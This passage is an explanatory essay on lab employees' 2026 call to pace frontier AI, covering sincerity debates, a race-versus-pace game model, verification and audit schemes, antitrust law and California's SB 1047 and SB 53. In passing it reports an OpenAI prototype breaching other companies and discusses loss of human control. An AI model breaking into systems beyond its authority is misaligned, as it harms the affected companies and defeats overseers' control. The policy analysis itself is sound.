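Critics quickly offered less flattering explanations. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed regulatory capture and virtue signalling among the first objections to the statement and said all of the objections had some merit. Critics also suspect hype, arguing that a company advertises its product by warning that it is dangerously powerful.

There is some evidence for both. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, it also announced what its chosen partners would pay once their free credits ran out. Fortune noted that Anthropic published its June warning while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A company preparing to go public benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful models.

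Many letters and essays also appeared in late July in which companies' principles tended to match their business interests. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI models run on, argued for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The day before the employees' statement, Dario Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models.

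Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, made a more careful version of the charge in September. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to Amodei's essay on slowing down, so its argument is more about a chief executive than about the July signatories. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's share sale.

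This test is reasonable because it depends on a sacrifice that a sincere person would accept and an advertiser would avoid. The share sale is not conclusive, however, because someone who believes that rivals will race ahead regardless could sincerely want the money to stay in front of them. Since that belief can excuse almost any profitable decision, outsiders should give more weight to decisions that clearly require a sacrifice.

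Several kinds of evidence would help to separate alarm from salesmanship:

- **Costs.** A company that is sincerely alarmed should sometimes give up money or accept binding limits on its own work. Employees can give up their jobs, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic later did.
- **Private views.** If internal messages showed staff joking about their public warnings, or planning around much slower progress, the advertising explanation would become far more likely.
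- **Consistency.** Warnings that continue when they hurt sales, or after a company falls behind, are harder to explain as marketing.
- **The rules a company supports.** A company trying to keep out competitors should favour rules that burden newcomers and leave its own largest projects alone.

The evidence on costs is mixed. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but the restriction also brought it a lot of attention. OpenAI's account of the breach made it less attractive as a supplier, since customers do not want one whose models break into other companies. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could not easily have kept quiet.

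The statement fits the charge of keeping out competitors rather badly. It concerns the frontier, where the signatories' own employers work, and it proposes no licence or fee that a small company would struggle to afford. A slowdown could still protect the companies in front, and Anthropic, which Karpf regards as the leader, had the highest share of staff who signed. But people at companies further behind signed too. They might gain from slowing the leader, but a theory that can explain signatures from both the leaders and the laggards doesn't predict very much.

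The comments also don't read like advertising. Only two of the 70 commenters name one of their employer's products, and both of them (Joseph and his colleague Alex Cloud) mention Claude to explain why its progress worries them. One anonymous Meta employee signed despite thinking that people had exaggerated the security skills of frontier models. An anonymous Anthropic employee was frightened that politicians still suspected the capabilities "might be marketing" when people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four.

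Robert O'Callahan, a senior software engineer at Google, responded to the charge of ulterior motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he had signed for "a very simple reason: I agree with the statement", and that he believed the other signatories he knew were all sincere. He suspected that critics alleged ulterior motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed that things were this serious. He wrote that he and other signatories do believe this, and that "it is disturbing".

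O'Callahan's testimony about his colleagues is useful because he has worked with them and most of the critics have not. His explanation of the critics is weaker because he is guessing at their motives, as they are at his. He also cannot vouch for the motives of the executives and companies that endorsed the statement.

Sincere alarm explains most of the employees' signatures better than commercial interest does. Few of them could expect a petition to raise the value of their shares much, and many wrote things that a marketing department would not have approved. Commercial interest more plausibly helps explain why companies endorsed the statement and why executives publicise some dangers more readily than others. The same person can have both motives, fearing a technology while expecting to get rich from it.

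The signatories can be sincere and still be wrong. Frontier AI labs attract people who already expect AI to become extremely powerful, so their staff's high level of alarm is partly a result of who applies for the jobs. The signatories' detailed reports of how their work has changed are better evidence than the strength of their feelings. Karpf doubts that even a sincere company can be trusted to restrain itself. He argues that banking supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that outside monitors invited in by an AI company lack that backing.

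## Why ask the government when the companies could slow down themselves?

A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the field as a whole may go just as fast without it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma.

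### A model with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to pace or to race. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, including money, prestige and safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B paces, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true of B, so both labs race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paced. Promises don't help, because a lab that believes its rival's promise to pace still gains by racing.

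Now suppose that somebody imposes a penalty of 3 on any lab that races, and catches a racing lab with probability *p*. Racing then costs 3*p* on average. If B paces, A gets 4 − 3*p* by racing and 3 by pacing, so pacing is better when

4 − 3*p* < 3, which means *p* > 1/3.

If B races, A gets 2 − 3*p* by racing and 1 by pacing, so pacing is again better when *p* > 1/3. The threshold is the same because a lab that isn't caught gains exactly 1 by racing, whether its rival paces or races. For example, if inspectors catch half of all racing, A gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by pacing when B paces, and 0.5 by racing and 1 by pacing when B races.

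More generally, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from racing divided by the penalty. If the gain doubled to 2, inspectors would have to catch racing more than two-thirds of the time. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter racing. Deterrence is difficult in practice because the prize is enormous. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A lab that expects to win might accept a fine that would ruin an ordinary company.

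False alarms also weaken the incentive to pace. If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *p* and wrongly penalise a pacing lab with probability *q*, pacing is better only when *p* − *q* exceeds one third. If *q* is 20%, inspectors would need to catch racing more than 53% of the time.

The July 2026 signatories asked for "technical and governance tools". In this model, technical tools let inspectors catch more racing and make fewer mistakes, and governance tools supply the penalty, which labs have no authority to impose on one another.

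### What the model leaves out

Labs choose repeatedly whether to pace or race, so they can retaliate against a lab that cheats. Suppose each lab paces until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore doesn't benefit a lab that values each round at least half as much as the one before. Companies could in theory sustain a slowdown this way without government. But they would need to be able to detect cheating, and later rounds would have to matter. Many signatories fear that automated AI development could give one lab a decisive lead, in which case retaliation would come too late.

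The payoffs may also be wrong. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the lab expects that even the winner might lose control of its AI. Each lab then prefers to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races. Each lab still needs to verify that the other is pacing, but penalties are no longer necessary. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did makes sense with these payoffs. With the original ones, a lab that knew its rivals had slowed would speed up.

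The model has only two identical labs. In reality, a single defector can undermine an agreement among many labs, and a leading lab may favor a freeze that a lagging one would oppose. The model also counts only the labs' gains and losses, leaving out people an accident might harm and patients who would wait longer for a treatment that AI might help find.

Felstead's main example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which drew tens of thousands of signatures but didn't persuade any lab to pause. Felstead says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. That fits the model, but it is not the only explanation. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. A lab run by someone who believed that would have ignored the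 letter even if every rival had stopped.

### What a pacing mechanism might contain

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the problem, and work resumes once the developers meet a safety threshold. The paper does not specify which test results should trigger a pause or what makes two models "similar", both of which are hard to decide.

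Their scheme is an emergency brake, whereas pacing automated AI development might require a continuous limit. Either would need much of the same equipment.

The first part is reporting on how companies train models and use them internally. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose comment Mowshowitz reproduces, wants to start with stronger transparency about both, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the information. Reporting on internal use is especially important because a company could keep its best model to itself for months and use it to build the next one, and a regulator who looked only at released products would miss this. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes as a check on false reports, so an employee could tell a trusted outsider if the company had skipped a test.

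Computing power offers a second check, because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips. Cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off customers who ignored them, though this would not affect a lab that owns its data centres. Alaga and Schuett also describe how to confirm that a company is running the same model that auditors tested. Auditors would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model, and the computing provider would check that it matched the model in use. In the longer term, chips might run only models that an auditor had approved.

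Mowshowitz also cites research in which MIRI concluded that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough detail. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the reported work and check whether the results matched. None of these methods would find a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

The third part is outside inspection by evaluators embedded in the companies, which Amodei regards as the key to verifying any promise to pace development. In his plan, the evaluators would examine both a company's training process and its finished products, and would report incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

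The last part is an authority that can halt a release. The heads of two frontier labs proposed one in the two months before the July 2026 statement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei modeled his on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight.

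| | Amodei, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those that pass thresholds on regularly updated benchmarks |
| Who tests them | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | A new standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| What they test for | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three | Cybersecurity, biological and other severe risks, plus deception and attempts to bypass safeguards |
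| Power over release | The government could block or reverse a release | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a model would have to pass before entering the US market |
| Power over development | None at first, though Amodei expects that stronger measures may become necessary | The body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs |

The last row matters most to the signatories' request. An agency that can only block releases helps protect the public from a dangerous product, but it does not stop a lab from using the blocked model to build a better one. The body Hassabis proposed could do more, although he mentions a slowdown only briefly and does not say what would trigger it. By November, Amodei wanted legislation to cover the speed of development as well.

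The two proposals also overlap considerably. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman all wanted independent testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, with the United States setting the terms. Hassabis would have industry pay most of the costs so the body could afford expert staff and computing power. That funding makes Karpf's doubts about self-policing harder to dismiss, even though Hassabis wants independent experts on the board.

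### Why competition law gets in the way

Labs that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might condemn it without asking whether it made anyone safer.

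Safety might not be a good defence under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

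Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating hold labs to an agreement to pause, but they also create legal risk because they are good evidence that the agreement exists. If each lab decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but nothing holds any lab to its decision.

Alaga and Schuett favour a compromise in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one lab's model fails a test, the auditor tells the other labs to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output, which is what worries competition lawyers.

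Verification also requires labs to share information, which carries antitrust risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports the Justice Department's position that exchanging information can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act even without proof of an agreement to fix prices. The department argues this in court filings, and judges may not always accept it, but it gives labs a reason to be careful about telling each other what they plan to train. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing a March 2026 Lawfare article, gives this as an example of cooperation that antitrust worries may be holding back.

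Public talk of pacing can get a lab sued. In mid-September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. About a week later, a lawsuit accused their companies and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The complaint does not prove that the companies agreed to anything.

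Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, when AI companies asked for a broad one so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Their request met a lot of suspicion. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

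Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies could sincerely want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves. He has a point, because a binding law would make a private agreement less necessary. But Congress is slow, and a company that expects trouble within a year or two could sincerely want both a law and permission to agree on limits until it passes.

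The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes an informal survey in which hardly any antitrust experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption from antitrust law. The most common answer was that existing law would be enough, with some help from official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, which is a good reason to keep any permission narrow.

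Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It is also the least likely solution in the near term. Alaga and Schuett suggest using an existing provision, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under that Act. The US government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

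So labs have a reason to go to the government even if they trust each other completely. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed by chief executives who asked for help slowing down. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, in a comment that The Next Web quoted.

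Anthropic had already argued in its June report that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world any process for deciding what to do next. If the new front-runner were less careful, the pause could make things worse. Most of the signatories also do not run a company, so an engineer at Google, for example, can resign but cannot make Google slow down.

Sinofsky is right, however, that the companies could take smaller steps themselves. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the July breach, so a lab can evidently survive a short pause. A lab can also publish more about its internal use of AI, admit outside evaluators or move staff into safety research without anyone else's agreement. Mowshowitz thinks that moving staff into safety research would be in each lab's own interest, because they all underinvest in it. A lab that is six months ahead,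 for example, could spend three extra months on safety and still be in front.

Executives who signed the statement therefore deserve some scepticism if they do none of these things. But their inaction would not show that a single company could bring about the long, field-wide slowdown that the signatories want as an option.

### "Why would China wait?"

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" There is no good answer to his question if only American labs slow down, which is partly why the signatories asked for an international effort. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in June that developers in the United States and China would need to stop at the same time under independent verification. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks those two countries would be enough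 to begin with.

No authority above the two countries could impose the penalty. Each country could punish the other only by resuming the race, which works if it notices cheating before falling too far behind. Verification is therefore even more important between countries than between companies. It also creates a security problem, because spies would want to target auditors with access to the best models, and the auditors would probably have weaker defences than the labs.

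In 2023, Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons to think the worry about China was overblown. They expected American pauses to be too short for China to catch up, US export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and those companies to hold back from building frontier language models for fear of their own government. The last reason is now much weaker. Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. The other two still have some force, but the first applies only to short pauses.

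Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China. The controls protect the American lead, which gives American companies room to slow down. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that pacing is really meant to keep China behind. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, not one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* (2026). ITPro also found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to the American body that Hassabis proposed, except to sell in the US market. By autumn, the American and Chinese governments had at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

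Catalini's objection is a strong argument against slowing down first and hoping that China follows, but a much weaker one against the July 2026 statement, because developing ways to verify an agreement does not require anyone to slow down yet.

### Would international controls concentrate power?

Some critics responded to the statement with warnings of "international tyranny". Mowshowitz dismissed them, complaining that they object to any cooperation regardless of its contents. But their concern is serious, because an authority that could monitor every large training run and halt any of them would have great power over a widely used technology. It could favour some companies, or suppress models whose answers its members disliked.

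Amodei shares part of this concern, warning that AI could help governments entrench themselves. His June proposal would limit the power to block models to the four listed risks and include protections against political favouritism. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading lab could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a lagging lab could do so to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protected channels for whistleblowers, which would make cheating harder to hide.

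The most persuasive answer to the critics is that an uncontrolled race could also concentrate power. If automated AI development gives one company or country a large and lasting lead, everyone else will depend on its restraint. Daniel Faggella, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a "terrible extreme" on each side, either international tyranny or a world full of uncontrollable AI. He reads the statement as an attempt to avoid both.

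That is a good argument for having some controls, but it does not mean that any particular controls would be safe. One sensible precaution would be to separate the power to inspect from the power to stop development, with inspectors publishing their findings and elected governments deciding how to respond. The signatories did not ask for this or any other safeguard, so people who fear concentrated power have good reason to wait for a detailed proposal before giving their support.

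### The case for openness

In the same week, many companies proposed the opposite remedy, spreading powerful AI more widely. According to Willison, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, had backed the 24 July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* by early August. Its signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They said that relying on a few providers also weakens competition and creates "single points of failure", whereas open-weight models let a broad community look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Meta supported the letter, in keeping with Mark Zuckerberg's objection to tight control of AI.

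The recent Hugging Face breach supported the letter's signatories because it involved an OpenAI prototype that nobody outside the company could examine. Openness also directly addresses the fear of concentrated power, since no authority can easily take away a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Alaga and Schuett conclude that labs in their scheme should not release frontier models openly, because a lab might have to restrict access to one model after a similar one turned out to be dangerous. The July 2026 signatories wanted to be able to control how quickly companies automate their research, and publishing a finished model also reveals little about that pace.

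The letter also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Three days later, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while insisting that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Distillation affects the argument about pacing because it helps followers catch up cheaply. The faster they catch up, the less time a leading lab can spend on safety without losing its lead.

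Hassabis's proposal offers a partial compromise. It would hold open and closed frontier models to the same tests, and the strongest open-weight models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Everything below the frontier, including most work by startups and universities, would be exempt, so developers could keep releasing smaller models openly.

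## Had lab staff asked governments for rules or a slowdown before?

Staff at frontier AI labs had asked a government for rules at least once before. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a safety bill. Earlier appeals for a slowdown came mostly from people outside the labs.

### Two appeals in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't pause quickly, the letter asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

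The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. They replied, "That point is now." So one of the labs had already published a version of the pacing idea by early 2023.

The signatories said the pause should be verifiable, but as Fortune (2023) pointed out, they didn't explain how anyone would verify it. The July 2026 signatories asked the US government to help solve roughly this problem.

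More than 1,100 people had signed by the evening of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and the total eventually reached 31,810. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Fortune reported, along with academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At least one signatory, Victoria Krakovna, worked at DeepMind, but she had co-founded the institute that published the letter. The number of lab employees who signed can't be determined from the total, which counts all signatories together. No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

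Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should give the danger of AI wiping out humanity the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of three competing labs, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Again there was no count of lab staff, and the signatories also included philosophers, lawyers and economists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

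The sentence is not addressed to anyone and contains no request. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and John Schulman signed the July 2026 statement for the same reason. They had some success, as a California Assembly committee cited the sentence in its July 2025 analysis of a new AI bill. But a chief executive could sign it without agreeing to any particular law, and the signatories' employers soon disagreed about an actual one.

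### The bill that lab staff supported

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and to include tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not have released a model that posed such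 a risk.

From 2026, developers would also have needed an annual outside audit. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the rules.

If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent risk to the public, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For repeat offences the limit was 30%. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could therefore owe up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for each later one.

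The bill regulated labs but did not pace them, because it set no limit on how fast they could improve their models. The shutdown rule came closest to pacing, since a "full shutdown" included halting the training of a model. Each large developer would, in effect, have needed a way to halt its own training. The bill did not give several companies a way to slow down together, which is what the July 2026 signatories wanted.

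The employees published their letter on 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 and repeated the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them worked at companies that opposed the bill. Of those, 19 were at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

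At least 39 signatories were current lab staff. The count of 37 excludes companies that did not oppose the bill, so it omits Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. Some of the anonymous signatories may also have worked at the opposing companies. Other signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, no longer worked in the industry.

The signatories argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, and that the bill was a meaningful step forward. Lab staff were unusually well placed to judge whether testing was feasible, since they would do it, but they had no special expertise on whether California was the right government to require it.

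### Where their employers stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and xAI supported it. Anthropic hesitated over an early version but supported the bill after changes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. So some signatories agreed with their employer, while the 37 publicly contradicted theirs.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that weapons risks were a national security matter, that states lacked the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country's technological lead. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It did not argue that testing models for severe harms was infeasible.

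Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), answered two days later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They said the federal measures OpenAI favoured would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the bill would make the company show it was keeping those promises.

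Saunders and Kokotajlo dismissed the warning about an exodus because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. This is a good answer to the threat of moving headquarters, but it doesn't address the other half of the warning, which OpenAI had taken from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might not release some models in the state.

They complained most sharply that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation and then opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table". Lovely (2024) made the same charge against the industry's leaders in general in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. The charge is a little too simple, because a company can sincerely want federal rules but not state ones. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so OpenAI's position meant no binding rules for the time being.

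### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 20 days after the employees published their letter. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

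He did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the text. His reply appears in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

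Wiener had a point, since a worry about small models is a reason to broaden the bill. A year later Newsom also signed a law that selects models by computing power, so this objection probably wasn't decisive. His concern about holding back innovation fits his later decisions better. He began the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because a governor who had given in to it would be unlikely to say so.

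Newsom did not mention the employees in his veto message. Their strongest claim was that testing was feasible, which neither he nor OpenAI had denied. Newsom said he lacked evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and the employees' short letter gave him their judgement but no data.

Belfield argues that experts persuade best when they are more united than their opponents, which also helps to explain the failure. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, an equally famous AI researcher at Stanford, opposed it. Newsom then chose Li as one of three leaders of a group to advise him on what to do instead.

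### What SB 53 kept

The advisory group published its report in June 2025. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, but it included little about legal liability.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the first version as largely a whistleblower bill that disappointed some supporters of SB 1047. After the report came out, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

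| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Had to include tests for critical harm and meet a standard of reasonable care | Large developers publish a plan and choose their own tests and safeguards |
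| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No such requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
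| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure duties but dropped most of those that could have stopped a company from doing something. For the developer in the earlier example, which spent $200 million on computing power, the largest penalty for a first offence falls from $20 million to $1 million. In July 2025 the Assembly committee tried to restore some of what was missing by adding annual outside audits from 2030, but these were not in the final law.

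The law still has some value. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that some reported too little for the public to judge. A company can quietly abandon a voluntary plan, but under SB 53 it can be fined for breaking its published one.

Companies accepted this bill much more readily. According to a Project Liberty newsletter, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and most companies stayed neutral while Anthropic endorsed the bill. That August, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align California's rules with those elsewhere, including a European code of practice that OpenAI intended to sign. A year earlier, the company had wanted states to leave frontier safety to the federal government.

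### Did the employees' letter help to produce SB 53?

In their letter, the employees asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. If the letter influenced policy, it most likely did so by helping bring about SB 53.

SB 53 came about a year after the letter, and other events during that year could also have led to it. Most of the ideas in SB 53 were already in SB 1047, which the legislature had passed before the employees wrote the letter, so those ideas did not originate with the letter.

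The whistleblower clause in SB 1047 is a partial exception. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that legislators expanded it after a committee recommended doing so in June 2024, shortly after staff from OpenAI and Google had published a different letter, "Right to Warn". But other events could also have prompted the change. OpenAI had recently disbanded a safety committee, and Vox had revealed that departing staff risked losing their stock options unless they signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company.

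Newsom did not cite the employees when he signed SB 53 either. He wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law built on his expert group's report. By contrast, the sponsors of SB 1047 listed more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies in their press release after the veto, as part of a coalition that also included over 70 academics, more than 180 artists and several large unions.

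The expert report is the strongest rival explanation, because Wiener added most of the provisions only after it appeared. The report also contained some of the evidence Newsom had asked for, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated two of its examples. In April 2025, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattack skills. Lab staff ran the tests behind both disclosures, so employees may have influenced SB 53 more through their ordinary work than through their petition.

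There were other causes too. Wiener was determined to try again, Congress had still not passed a law, and New York's legislature had approved a similar bill that June.

Without the employees' letter, Newsom would almost certainly still have vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener would probably still have returned with something like SB 53. The letter may have helped indirectly. On the day of the veto, Newsom promised to work with experts on a replacement, and SB 1047's many supporters gave him more reason to do so. Lab staff were a small but unusually credible part of that support, so they deserve at most a small share of the credit for SB 53, which is much weaker than the law they wanted.

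### Two broader appeals in 2025

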